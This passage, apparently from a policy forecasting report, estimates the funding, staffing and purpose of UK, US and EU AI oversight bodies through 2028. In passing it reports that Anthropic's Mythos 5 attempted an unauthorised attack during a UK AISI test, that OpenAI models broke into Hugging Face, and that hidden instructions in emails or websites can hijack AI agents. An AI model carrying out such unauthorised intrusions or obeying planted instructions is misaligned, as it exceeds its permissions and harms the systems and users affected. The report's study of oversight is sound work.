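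UK AISI, which has no mandate to promote competitiveness, measured the same gap in hacking at four to seven months. UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 together and reported that it performed well below the leading models. A coder who classified such tests by subject alone would see no difference between them, so the choice of which models to publish on is better evidence of purpose.

Standards are similarly ambiguous. One American item describes an initiative to help people adopt AI agents with confidence, which mainly serves industry. Another lists good testing practices from an international network of institutes that includes the British one. Only the first fits the mandate's language about American dominance.

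Competitiveness-minded officials chose a catastrophic-risk subject for the chemistry test, DualChem. Its 600 questions, which experts wrote or selected, cover chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale built the test with the centre, and its policy head, Max Fenkell, told FedScoop that the government chose chemistry. Scale ran the test on about 30 frontier models, which answered roughly half the questions correctly. The best answered about two-thirds correctly. Models usually answered questions even when they identified them as potentially dangerous.

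That result is unflattering to the industry, but it came from a company and described models in general. Scale also stands to gain from more government testing, since it sells testing services and Fenkell said it could build similar tests in any other subject.

These counts measure publications, not effort. The 21-page report on GLM-5.2 and a short notice about a partnership each count once, and classified tests are not counted. Weighting each item by the staff time it took would be better, but neither body publishes staff time.

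### How Britain divided its October 2026 package

None of the three main bodies publishes how many of its technical staff work on each type of risk. The EU AI Office comes closest, publishing a count of staff by unit. The British package of October 2026 gives more detail on funding.

EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026) counts £415 million for four security programmes and £206 million for everything else, so by its count two-thirds of the money goes to security. The government did not publish the £621 million total, but that figure is close to the roughly £600 million that Reuters and Sky News reported.

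"Security" is too broad a category for this purpose, because it includes both tests of AI models and new vaccines. It also includes a £25 million challenge fund for British AI and cyber companies, which is better classed as industry support. The table regroups the same items.

| Purpose | Items | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI oversight | UK AISI | £120 million | 19% |
| Other security | Biosecurity (£165 million), a vulnerability centre (£70 million), the National Cyber Shield without its challenge fund (£35 million) | £270 million | 43% |
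| Industry | Sovereign AI Fund (£60 million), research and procurement (£60 million), local partnerships (£30 million), cyber challenge fund (£25 million), chip-design academy (£18 million), challenge prize (£15 million) | £208 million | 33% |
| Economic research | AI Economics Institute | £23 million | 4% |

Industry therefore receives £1.73 for every pound spent on frontier oversight. Adding biosecurity would raise the catastrophic-risk share to 46 per cent, but the biosecurity money pays for defences against an attack and does not help anyone check an AI model. The shares are approximate because the items cover different or unstated periods. They exclude £10 million a year for research on AI's effects on jobs and industry, and the credits and services that OpenAI and Anthropic promised to the AI Biosecurity Lab.

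Funding has shifted toward oversight since 2025. The earlier plan gave the Sovereign AI unit up to £500 million and UK AISI £240 million, or 48 pence for each pound of industrial investment. In the October package, UK AISI received twice as much as the Sovereign AI Fund. A forecaster should give this reversal more weight than the £1.73 figure, because new funding is better evidence of ministers' current priorities than old totals are.

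### The letter on AI that improves itself

UK AISI gave the clearest sign of its own priorities in its letter to the Prime Minister dated 29 November 2026, five weeks after the package. In it, de Zoete and Burnikell wrote that AI companies are "now using AI to build their next models" and that there is evidence this is speeding up development (Self 2026, *Burnham*). They thought AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they were "highly uncertain".

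The concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. The Straits Times quoted the institute as saying that this prospect "has come a lot closer in recent months". The directors also warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

The letter is about loss of control, which the February 2025 announcement of the institute's new name did not mention. In the October package, only the institute's £120 million directly funds work on this risk, and some of that money will go to other work. Cyber defences and vaccines would limit the damage from some accidents, but they would not show whether a company had lost control of a system.

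Alongside the letter, Burnham created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" for the G20 built on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The institute will publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, according to the Prime Minister's Office. Burnham also offered the institute's expertise to other countries.

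The letter cannot have caused all of this, because Burnham announced the committee and the compact the day after it was dated, and governments need longer than that to prepare such plans. He had also just spoken to the heads of two AI companies and was responding to the attack on the work and pensions ministry. The institute had probably briefed him earlier, and the letter put its advice on record. So far the decisions have changed the government's agenda but have not required any company to act differently.

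The evidence can now go into the procedure, starting from even odds. For UK AISI, the loss of "safety" from its name divides the odds by 1.25. Its publications multiply them by the full 2. The October money gets 2 instead of the maximum 3, because the division inside the institute is unknown. The decisions of November get 2 out of a possible 5, because their cause is uncertain:

0.8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 6.4

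That corresponds to a probability of 86 per cent. But the same ministers fund the institute and listen to it, so the pieces of evidence overlap, and 80 per cent is a better estimate.

For the American centre, the mandate again divides the odds by 1.25. Its publications are mixed, and there is no public breakdown of its staff. Its largest known role in a decision was in the June export controls on Anthropic's models. Those controls concerned a dangerous ability, but other officials decided to impose them. The odds are therefore 0.8, or a probability of 44 per cent. A published assessment of a new American model would raise this estimate, while another year of reports only on Chinese models would lower it.

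### Whether the framing matters

Some people who want more oversight accept the language of security and competition because it brings in money for the same tests. Legislators who would not fund "AI safety" may fund a centre that examines Chinese models, and its staff can use the same equipment to test American ones.

The shared test of Kimi K3 and the similar British and American estimates of the gap with Chinese models support the claim that the tests are the same. The British record is the best evidence that a security framing does not have to displace work on loss of control. The American centre also signed pre-release testing agreements with three more companies under its competition mandate.

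The claim about money has weaker support. After the British renaming, the 2025 spending plan cut UK AISI's budget, and the large increase came 20 months later, after Mythos had alarmed ministers. Alarm about particular models explains that increase better than the new name does. Congress gave the American centre up to $10 million before its 2025 renaming and the same afterwards. The president requested more for fiscal 2027, but Congress has not yet approved it.

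Critics of the framing argue first that a body focused on security or competition will neglect loss of control, and the American publications are consistent with that claim. The instruction to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" could worsen this neglect. Officials can demonstrate hacking in a test, but UK AISI's directors expect clear evidence of runaway self-improvement to come late. A centre that waited for a demonstration might start work after the best time to act. However, the mandate does not forbid work on other risks, so a willing director could still study loss of control.

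They also object that such a body will soften findings about its own country's companies. The disappearance of American models from the centre's published assessments is strong evidence of selective publication, but no evidence that anyone altered a finding. Officials gave a security reason for the June 2026 pause, which is plausible for tests of hacking or weapons but does not explain why the centre listed no assessment of an American model in the 12 months beforehand.

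An agency's choice of which results to publish can mislead readers even when every result is correct. In a post on attacks that hijack AI agents by hiding instructions in emails or websites, NIST noted that DeepSeek's models were more vulnerable than leading American ones. That comparison may well be accurate, but readers also need to know how often the American models failed and whether their developers fixed the problem.

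Britain provides a partial test of the same objection. On the day of the renaming, the government announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services. This commercial partnership did not stop UK AISI from publishing an investigation in October 2026, embarrassing for Anthropic, into why the company's Mythos 5 had attempted an unauthorised attack during one of UK AISI's tests.

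However, Anthropic is American, while Google DeepMind is based in London. None of the 72 British posts mentions a Google model's failure in its title or summary, and the only one that names Google there announces a closer partnership. This is weak evidence that the institute is soft on Google, because Google's models may appear in tests that cover several companies, or may have behaved better. A critical report on a Google model would be stronger evidence of the institute's independence than another on OpenAI or Anthropic.

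On present evidence, the critics are largely right about what the American centre publishes, but the British record shows that an institute with "security" in its name can publish a different kind of work. Their mandates may explain the difference. Britain told its institute to study serious risks, whereas the United States also told its centre to protect American companies from foreign regulation and to help them lead in standards. Negative findings about those companies would make both tasks harder.

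## Choosing leading indicators

Governments publish budgets and headcounts once or twice a year, often late, and an oversight body's capacity can change a lot in between. Updating a forecast in the meantime requires leading indicators, which are observable signs that tend to change before capacity does.

A good leading indicator changes early enough to be useful, is public so that two people can check it, and is hard to fake. Budget allocations are harder to fake than ministerial speeches, because a committee that gives one programme more money must usually give another less. There should also be a reason for the indicator to change before capacity does. Job notices meet this test because an agency has to advertise most posts before anyone can start work in them. Without such a reason, a pattern in two or three past cases is probably chance.

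The lead times in the table are rough estimates, based mainly on events in 2025 and 2026.

| Indicator | Source | Typical lead time | What it predicts | How it misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget requests and plans | President's budget, departments' allocations | 6 to 12 months | Money | Congress or a finance minister can override it |
| Committee marks (draft spending bills) | Appropriations committees | 1 to 10 months | Money | Summaries leave out small bodies |
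| Bills reported out of committee | Congressional records | 6 months or more | Legal powers, spending limits | Most authorize without paying, and many lapse |
| Job notices and closing dates | Careers pages | 3 to 9 months | Staff | Replacements look like growth |
| Filled leadership posts | Official announcements | 3 to 12 months | Staff, influence | A new head may leave within weeks |
| Signed testing agreements | Agencies and companies | 0 to 6 months | Model access | Signing does not guarantee tests |
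| Findings credited in system cards | Companies' model reports | 0 to 6 months | Access, influence | The company chooses whom to credit |
| Compute contracts | Tender notices | 6 to 18 months | Compute | Many users may share the chips |
| Publication rate | The body's website | 0 to 6 months | Influence, purpose | Secret work looks like inactivity |
| Staff departures | News, career profiles | 3 to 12 months | Staff | Famous names hide the overall rate |
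| Parliamentary inquiries | Letters, hearings | 3 to 18 months | Powers, money | They often follow the damage |
| Public concern | Polls, news coverage | 3 to 24 months | Money | The money may go to another body |

Budget requests have been poor predictors of NIST's funding. For fiscal 2026 the president asked Congress to cut the agency's research account by 17.5 per cent, from $857.2 million to $707.2 million. Congress cut it by 1.6 per cent, according to a March presentation by Gates and Szakal. It also kept all $175 million for a manufacturing programme that the president wanted to end. Both requests were for cuts, so Congress may respond differently to the increase he wants for the AI centre.

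Committee marks are more reliable, but the House and Senate committees can release theirs months apart. For 2027, the Senate Appropriations Committee released its mark six months after the House committee did.

### Two backward tests

One way to check the indicators is to look at what each showed 12, six and three months before a known outcome. For Britain, that outcome is the extra £120 million for UK AISI, which the Treasury announced on 24 October 2026. For the United States, it is CAISI's loss of influence during 2026, dated here to about 9 June, when officials halted its public reports.

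In the tables, a hit means the indicator pointed towards what happened, a miss means it showed no relevant change, and a false alarm means it pointed the other way. A dash means there is no dated reading to score.

| UK AISI's funding increase | October 2025 | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget plans | False alarm: £66 million falling to £60 million | False alarm: same plan | False alarm: May memorandum showed a 13% cut |
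| Committee marks | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Bills reported | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Job notices | – | – | Hit: chief research officer at up to £240,000 |
| Leadership posts | False alarm: only an interim director | – | False alarm: same notice, read as a vacancy |
| Testing agreements | Miss: no known change | Miss | Miss |
| Credited findings | – | – | Hit: several, in two companies' cards |
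| Compute contracts | – | Miss: planned cloud purchase was for all researchers | Miss |
| Publication rate | – | – | – |
| Departures | – | – | – |
| Inquiries | – | – | – |
| Public concern | – | Hit: alarm over Mythos | Hit: OpenAI models had broken into Hugging Face |

Only 14 readings could be scored: four hits, five misses and five false alarms. The official budget was wrong every time because the Treasury can replace its plan in a day. Public concern was the most accurate indicator. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* also reported the funding increase alongside growing worry about security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models. No reading was a hit twelve months ahead.

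The June notice for a chief research officer appears in two rows with opposite marks, because it suggested both that the institute was expanding and that it had a gap in its senior leadership. Forecasters have to decide in advance which row such a notice belongs in, or they will read it as support for whatever they already believe.

| CAISI's loss of influence | June 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
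|---|---|---|---|
| Budget requests | Hit, probably by luck: cut sought for NIST research | Hit, probably by luck: same request | Miss: no new request yet |
| Committee marks | – | – | Miss: final 2026 act kept funding flat |
| Bills reported | Miss: none yet | Miss | Miss |
| Job notices | – | False alarm: call for AI experts | False alarm: research scientist post |
| Leadership posts | Hit: first director had left in February | – | – |
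| Testing agreements | Miss: still in force | Miss | Miss |
| Credited findings | – | – | – |
| Compute contracts | – | – | – |
| Publication rate | Miss: about six months without an assessment of an American model | Hit: about a year without one | Hit: more than a year without one |
| Departures | Hit: same director | – | – |
| Inquiries | Miss: none known | Miss | Miss |
| Public concern | – | – | – |

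Of the 20 readings that could be scored here, six were hits, 12 were misses and two were false alarms. Two of the hits came from the same departure, and the two budget hits concerned NIST as a whole. The lack of assessments of American models was the best warning, but it is easier to see in hindsight. A forecaster in 2025 might well have counted all publications and taken the large DeepSeek evaluation that September as a sign of health.

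One useful warning came from outside the twelve indicators. On 27 March, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the centre, including spreading the use of American AI, tracking competition with China and protecting American AI from adversaries. None of the five explicitly covered testing American models for danger, though "secure deployment" might include it.

Between April and June, more indicators wrongly pointed to capacity growth. In April, House members asked appropriators to fully fund NIST's AI work (*House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding*). In May, CAISI signed three testing agreements. On 16 June, a week after the halt, Gates and Szakal were still presenting the plan to raise the centre's funding.

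Senator Budd's letter came too late to help, three weeks after the halt, as did Chris Fall's resignation, about six weeks after it.

Two cases cannot show which indicators are best. If each of the twelve were a coin toss at each date, the chance that at least one would be right on all three dates in a given case would be

1 − (7/8)^12 ≈ 80 per cent

The tests are better for exposing weaknesses, such as the British budget plan's inability to anticipate a sudden decision, than for choosing a favourite.

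### Why money, people and influence diverge

Different people control the three indicators, and they work at different speeds. Managers advertise jobs they already have the money to fill. In June 2026, the money indicators still reflected decisions made months earlier, while the halt reflected that week's politics.

The same shock can also cause indicators to diverge. Mythos increased support for the centre in Congress, but most of the new authority that resulted went to other agencies. ABC News reported that by August, two months after the halt, even OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

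Additional funding can also serve a different purpose. NIST's plan for the requested increase covered tests for cyber and chemical or biological threats, as well as America's "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". A forecaster should therefore raise their estimate of funding in response to the request, but leave their estimate of catastrophic-risk work almost unchanged.

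### Weighting without double counting

Each indicator should mainly affect the forecast for the part of capacity that there is reason to expect it to precede. A budget mark should inform the funding forecast, and a credit in a system card should inform the forecasts of access and influence. If an indicator seems relevant to every forecast, it probably reflects general optimism.

Several indicators are successive stages of one process, and forecasters should replace the earlier stage with the later one. Once the Senate committee's figure for the centre is known, the president's request adds little information. Forecasters should also trace each news story to its original source. Many readers learned of the October plan to move three officials to the White House from Reuters, which was relaying a report by The Information, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

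Related signals that are not stages of one process need a discount. Suppose n signals would each multiply the odds by m if they stood alone, and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 for independent signals to 1 for copies. A reasonable approximation is

combined multiplier = m^(n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r))

Suppose a request, a letter from lawmakers and a favourable committee vote would each double the odds of a larger budget. Treating them as independent multiplies the odds by 8, which would raise a 20 per cent chance to 67 per cent. If the correlation between them, r, is 0.7, the exponent falls from 3 to 3 ÷ 2.4 = 1.25. The odds then rise by a factor of only 2^1.25 ≈ 2.4, and the chance rises to 37 per cent. Forecasters have to estimate r by judgement, but even a poor guess is better than assuming it is zero.

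Until there are more test cases, it is sensible not to let any single indicator more than double or halve the odds, except for events that nearly settle the question, such as a signed appropriation.

### How the indicators fail

Funding announcements often contain no new money for oversight, as with the £240 million for UK AISI in DSIT's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*. American budget totals can also mislead. NIST's funding rose 60 per cent, from $1,157 million in fiscal 2025 to $1,847 million in 2026, but 96 per cent of the rise was for local projects chosen by members of Congress, and the agency's own research funding fell by $13 million. A forecaster should compare the oversight body's own budget line with the previous year's.

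A vacancy can reflect growth, replacement of departing staff, or failed hiring. In its *Misuse Red Team* (2026) notice, the AI Security Institute sought researchers and engineers at every level from junior to principal, with a deadline of 30 September, 24 days before the funding announcement. The institute may have been preparing to grow, or it may have been replacing staff, since at the attrition rate estimated earlier it has to hire about 22 technical people a year just to stay the same size. If the same job reappears after its closing date, the institute most likely failed to fill it.

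Some job notices collect candidates for posts that may open later. The European Commission will keep responses to its AI Office call in a database and consult them whenever a post arises. Inviting an applicant to take its tests does not commit it to offering a job. The recruitment also depends on the EU's next seven-year budget, so a long list of applicants would be evidence of interest in the office but not of its growth.

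A lack of publications is the hardest sign to interpret, because a body may stop publishing either because it has lost its role or because it is working in secret. Secrecy is more likely if companies still credit the body's findings and it still advertises for testers with security clearance. In CAISI's case, Transformer's sources said that testing continued as before, but the companies credited it with no findings in their system cards. CAISI had probably kept much of its technical capacity while losing influence.

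Bodies may also start to optimise whatever outsiders watch, a problem known as Goodhart's law. An institute that knew funders were counting its posts could publish one report as four posts. An institute under pressure to reach 200 technical staff could reclassify some of its policy analysts as technical. Companies can also inflate an indicator by thanking a government tester in a system card for a trivial finding. Forecasters can best guard against this by preferring records that the body does not write itself, and by reading a sample of the items instead of only counting them.

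### Watch list for 2027

Thresholds work best when the forecaster sets the size of each update in advance. The updates must also balance, so that their average, weighted by how likely each result is, equals today's forecast. Take the 40 per cent chance that Congress gives the American centre more than $20 million for fiscal 2028. There is a 28 per cent chance that it passes that level in fiscal 2027. If success in 2027 would raise the 2028 forecast to 75 per cent, then failure must lower it to 26 per cent:

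0.28 × 75 + 0.72 × 26 ≈ 40

The first date depends on how long the next stopgap funding law lasts. The other updates in the table are judgements.

| Date | What to check | Threshold | Change to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| February or March 2027, or whenever Congress settles the year's funding | Final fiscal 2027 amount for the US centre | More than $20 million | Chance of more than $20 million in fiscal 2028 rises from 40% to 75%; otherwise it falls to 26% |
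| By 30 April | President's fiscal 2028 request for the centre | At least $50 million, or $11 million or less | Raise the same chance by 10 points, or lower it by 15 |
| About May | UK AISI's budget for 2027-28 in the responsible department's memorandum to Parliament | £120 million or more, or £90 million or less | Chance of more than £100 million in 2028-29 rises from 40% to 75%, or falls to 20% |
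| 30 June | UK AISI's published count of technical staff | At least 150 | Chance of reaching 200 by the end of 2027 rises from 5% to 25% |
| 30 June | US centre's assessments of new American models | At least one published in 2027 | Chance that most of its work concerns catastrophic risk rises from 44% to 55% |
| 31 July | Permanent director of the US centre | In office for at least four months, longer than Fall | Yearly chance of another loss of authority falls from 50% to 40% |
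| 31 July | Staff in the EU's two enforcement units | At least 90, or 75 or fewer | Forecast for the end of 2027 rises from 95 to 105, or falls to 85 |

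## Combining the parts into a forecast and scoring it

A watch list only helps someone who already has a forecast to update. The first forecast should start from base rates for how fast other regulators grew after their founding or after a crisis.

### How fast other regulators grew

Febrizio and Warren's *Regulators' Budget* (2020) reports that the staff of American federal regulators grew from 57,109 in 1960 to 277,700 in 2019, an average of 2.7 per cent a year. A newer edition runs to 2024, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Highlights of the Regulators' Budget Report 1960-2024* (2026).

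Annual growth was rarely close to the average. Staff grew by about 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and 1970s, then fell by 15 per cent between 1979 and 1984. Between 2001 and 2003 the total rose by 40 per cent, mainly because the government created an airport security agency after the September 11 attacks. That increase is a poor guide to how fast AI testing teams can grow, since an airport screener can start work after a few weeks of training.

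Individual agencies make better comparisons. The table uses Febrizio and Warren's figures for the nuclear, environmental and product safety regulators. Figures for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, come from its *Full-Time Equivalents History* (2018), which the agency has kept up to date. Those for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which opened after the 2008 financial crisis, come from Inside Mortgage Finance's *CFPB Staff Levels Jump 46 Percent, Bureau’s Financial Report Reveals* (2012) and *CFPB Staffing Up 2200% Over Two Years as Young Agency Ramps Up* (2014), and Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues FY 2015 financial report* (2015).

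| Agency | Fiscal years | Staff | Average change a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its predecessor | 1970 to 1980 | 220 to 3,114 | +30% |
| Environmental Protection Agency | 1970 to 1980 | 4,424 to 13,045 | +11% |
| CFPB, early growth | 2011 to 2013 | 663 to 1,335 | +42% |
| CFPB, later growth | 2013 to 2015 | 1,335 to 1,529 | +7% |
| SEC after Enron's collapse | 2002 to 2005 | 3,009 to 3,851 | +9% |
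| SEC, the next two years | 2005 to 2007 | 3,851 to 3,465 | −5% |
| SEC after the 2008 crisis | 2008 to 2013 | 3,511 to 4,023 | +3% |
| Consumer Product Safety Commission | 1980 to 1990 | 978 to 515 | −6% |

New regulators often grow quickly for a few years and then stop. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested 2,792 staff for fiscal 2026, fewer than it had in 1980 (*Congressional Budget Justification*, 2025). Established agencies grow much more slowly after a crisis and may not keep their gains. The SEC lost almost half of its post-Enron increase within two years.

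The SEC's record also shows how long hiring takes. In fiscal 2003 its authorized posts rose by 330, but its staff rose by only 51. It filled most of the gap the following year.

These examples probably make growth look too likely, because agencies that stayed small or disappeared are easy to forget. The Economic Regulatory Administration, which handled energy rules, had 2,255 staff in 1980 and 184 in 1990, and no longer exists. Well-established regulators have also shrunk recently. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits, cut its 2026 budget by 16.4 per cent after losing staff, according to regreport.info's *DOGE cuts to FDIC workforce live on in ’26 operating budget* (2025). The Federal Trade Commission lost 67 staff between 2024 and 2025, and its appropriation then fell by a tenth.

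AI oversight could grow faster than these precedents suggest. The bodies are so small that ten hires would increase CAISI's staff by about a third, and the technology they test improves far faster than reactors or mortgages. But CAISI lacks the CFPB's guaranteed funding from the Federal Reserve, which was capped by law, and its ability to take over staff from older regulators. AI bodies also compete for staff with much richer employers, and they may use AI agents for work that once required more people. A growth rate of 10 to 15 per cent a year is a reasonable starting point for a young body with new political support, with wide margins on both sides. The figures are all American, so they are weaker evidence for Britain and the EU.

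### The record of earlier forecasts

In his June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the mood in Washington would turn sombre in 2026 or 2027. He expected some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, by 2027 or 2028. The mood changed when he predicted, after Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. The project has not started, since companies still build the models and the government only tests or restricts them, but his deadline is up to two years away.

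In *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues in April 2025, the US government joins the committee that oversees the leading AI company. This happens in October 2027. Officials actually intervened sooner and more bluntly, by restricting two Anthropic models in June 2026, but they did not join any company's management. Kokotajlo's team and Aschenbrenner both correctly predicted that security officials would become central. Neither work helps much in forecasting the size of a testing institute.

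Other forecasters have mostly addressed questions other than government capacity. Users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether California's AI safety bill SB 1047 would become law, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. A bill can pass without funding, so such bets provide little information about capacity. The State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) includes, under "policy", a forecast that Visa or Mastercard will introduce a rule on purchases by AI agents. The report's publishers grade their predictions every year, which forecasters of government capacity could usefully do too.

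LEAP, a three-year survey of AI experts, skilled forecasters and the public, would be a natural place to ask about institutes' budgets. According to comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute revised its report after an error involving a question framed as a prediction of other people's answers. Anyone asking a panel whether a tester's findings influenced a minister should therefore make clear whether panellists are to give their own view or predict the panel's.

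Official plans are the best available record for budgets and staff, because they contain numbers and dates.

| Plan | Forecast | What happened | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, 2025 | AI Office reaches 140 staff by the end of 2025 | It passed 140 by June 2026 | Up to six months too early |
| European Commission, autumn 2025 | 35 more staff in about three months | About 20 more in ten months | Too high |
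| DSIT, October 2025 | £60 million a year for UK AISI until 2029-30 | The Treasury added £120 million a year later | Too low |
| President's fiscal 2026 budget | 17.5% cut to NIST's research account | 1.6% cut | Cut far too deep |

Hiring fell short of both staffing plans, while funding exceeded both budget plans. Four cases are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the SEC's experience after Enron, when its funding grew before its staff did. A forecaster should therefore predict fewer hires than official targets and treat official budgets as less certain than they look.

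### Whether errors about AI carry over to governments

Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compares 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Todd had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 per cent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

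Forecasters were less accurate about what AI could do than about how quickly the economy would respond, though their accuracy on capabilities varied by benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, their median forecast for FrontierMath in 2025 was 40 per cent, against an actual 40.7 per cent, but they were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a hacking test. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI not to have large effects on GDP or employment yet.

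Governments resemble the economy more than they resemble a benchmark, because faster AI does not shorten the budget calendar or a security check. It can bring the next frightening incident forward, though. The earlier estimates were a 35 per cent yearly chance of a serious shock and a 20 per cent chance that the shock would bring the American centre a large increase, or 7 per cent overall. If dangerous events come 1.5 times as fast as expected, the chance of a shock becomes

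1 − 0.65^1.5 = 48 per cent

and the chance of a large increase becomes 0.48 × 0.20, or about 10 per cent. A 50 per cent error about the speed of AI therefore changes this forecast by only about three points. The same error would do much more damage to a forecast of need, because the testers' workload grows with the models' abilities. Anyone who has underestimated AI should expect a wider gap between need and capacity, but only slightly more capacity.

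### Three forecasts for the end of 2028

The British forecast is for UK AISI's budget in the 2028-29 financial year. The American forecast is for the centre's fiscal 2028 appropriation, because Congress will probably not have settled the 2029 appropriation by December 2028. The European forecast is for the number of people in the EU AI Office's safety unit on 31 December 2028. Each forecast starts from a baseline and a trend, then allows for hiring limits, reversals and shocks. An asterisk marks a judgement.

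| Step | UK AISI budget | US appropriation | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | £60 million planned before the October 2026 addition | Up to $10 million | 38 staff |
| Trend | £100 million* | $20 million* | 56 staff* |
| Hiring limit | 133 to 173 technical staff* | 40 to 50 staff at the end of 2027* | About 36 hires needed in two years* |
| Chance of a reversal | 12%* | 7%* | 12%* |
| Chance that a shock brings a large increase | 17%* | 12%* | 8%* |

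**United Kingdom.** The trend assumes that the extra £120 million covers three years, which would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. If 20 per cent of the institute's technical staff leave each year, the stock-and-flow model gives a technical team of 133 at the end of 2028 at the recent hiring pace, and 173 at the institute's best pace. The old budget works out at about £545,000 for each of 110 technical staff. At that rate, a team of 133 would use £73 million a year and a team of 173 would use £94 million. The institute could spend the rest of the £100 million on compute and grants, or lose some of it. In its 2025 plan, DSIT kept the option of moving money away from programmes that underspend, and the institute's new department may do the same. The risk of losing money this way accounts for 4 points of the reversal estimate, and the risk of a political cut accounts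 for the other 8.

The chance of at least one serious shock in two years is 1 − 0.65², or 58 per cent. Multiplying this by a 30 per cent chance that UK AISI benefits from a shock gives a 17 per cent chance that both happen. The 30 per cent is higher than the American 20 per cent because Britain has already responded to a shock with money.

**United States.** The trend case is the $20 million in the House authorization bill, a likely compromise between flat funding and the president's request. Hiring limits make a much larger sum less likely without an incident. At IFP's figure of $454,000 a person, 50 employees would cost about $23 million, so $28 million would already leave room for other spending. A reversal is unlikely because Congress has kept the centre's funding steady for three years and rejected most of the proposed cut to NIST's research.

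**European Union.** In the office's last expansion, 57 per cent of new posts added to total staff. If the same share of the 40 planned posts does so, the two enforcement units will gain 23 people in 2027. The safety unit has about 53 per cent of the two units' present staff, so it would gain 12 of those people and grow from 38 to 50. Six more in 2028, based on its share of the office's recent growth, would bring it to 56. With 20 per cent attrition, the unit would need to hire 20 people in the first year and 16 in the second. A shock would have to come by about autumn 2027 to affect the 2028 budget, which lowers the chance of one in time to 8 per cent.

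The next table divides the probability among five outcomes. All the percentages are judgements, though those for ordinary British outcomes follow the earlier interpretations of the £120 million. Values within a range are treated as equally likely.

| Outcome | UK AISI budget | US appropriation | EU safety unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 12%: £40 million to £80 million | 7%: $8 million or less | 12%: 25 to 38 staff |
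| Ordinary, low | 11%: £90 million | 28%: $10 million | 23%: 39 to 47 |
| Ordinary, middle | 39%: £100 million | 20%: $20 million | 33%: 48 to 58 |
| Ordinary, high | 21%: £120 million | 33%: $28 million | 24%: 59 to 70 |
| Large increase after a shock | 17%: £140 million to £200 million | 12%: $40 million to $100 million | 8%: 71 to 100 |
| **Median** | **£100 million** | **$20 million** | **53 staff** |
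| **80% range** | **£73 million to £165 million** | **$10 million to $50 million** | **36 to 69 staff** |

To find the median, a forecaster adds the percentages from the top until they reach 50. The 80 per cent range runs from the value at 10 per cent to the value at 90 per cent. The British range is wider than the earlier £90 million to £120 million because it includes reversals and shocks.

The British and European medians imply growth of about 15 per cent a year, at the top of the base-rate range. The American median implies growth of 41 per cent a year for two years, similar to the CFPB's early growth, but the rate is that high only because the centre starts with so little money. Even at $50 million, its appropriation would be below the lowest estimate of need, $57 million.

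### Which assumptions matter most

For each forecast, one assumption moves the median more than the others.

| Forecast | Assumption | Change | New median |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI budget | Period that the £120 million covers | Four years, or two | £90 million, or £120 million |
| US appropriation | What Congress chooses in an ordinary year | Move 16 points from $28 million to $10 million, or 6 points from $20 million to $28 million | $10 million, or $28 million |
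| EU safety unit | Share of the 40 planned posts that add to staff | 25%, or 100% | 46 staff, or 62 |

Moving only 6 points of probability from $20 million to $28 million would raise the American median by $8 million, even though the forecaster's view had hardly changed. The 45 per cent chance of more than $20 million is a steadier summary and therefore the better figure to quote.

Doubling the chance of a large increase after a shock mainly raises the top of each range, to £182 million, $75 million and 82 staff. It also moves the British and American medians up to the next outcome. Doubling the chance of a reversal leaves those two medians unchanged and lowers the European median by three staff.

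Several people should fill in the table of outcomes separately and then average their percentages. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 86 per cent of the winning forecasting bots in autumn 2025 combined several forecasts. This is only modest evidence for averaging, since many losing bots may have done the same. Averaging cannot fix an error that everyone shares, such as misreading the Treasury's announcement.

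### Growth and purpose

Growth and purpose need separate forecasts.

| Body | Chance of growth | Chance that most technical work in 2028 concerns catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | 92% (budget above £66 million) | 75% |
| US centre | 65% (appropriation above $10 million) | 45% |
| EU safety unit | 88% (more than 38 staff) | 70% |

The first column follows from the table of outcomes. In the second, the figures for UK AISI and the American centre are the earlier estimates of 80 and 44 per cent, moved slightly towards 50 per cent because ministers and directors have two more years to change course. The European figure is a new judgement based on the EU's code of practice for the most advanced models, which concentrates on weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

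Multiplying the columns gives the combined chance only if growth and purpose are independent. In the United States, money that follows an accident would probably pay for tests of dangerous abilities, while money that follows a trade dispute with China might pay for more comparisons with Chinese models. A forecaster should therefore estimate the chance of each purpose separately for each cause of growth.

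### Scoring

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from the outcome. For a yes-or-no question it is

(probability − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25.
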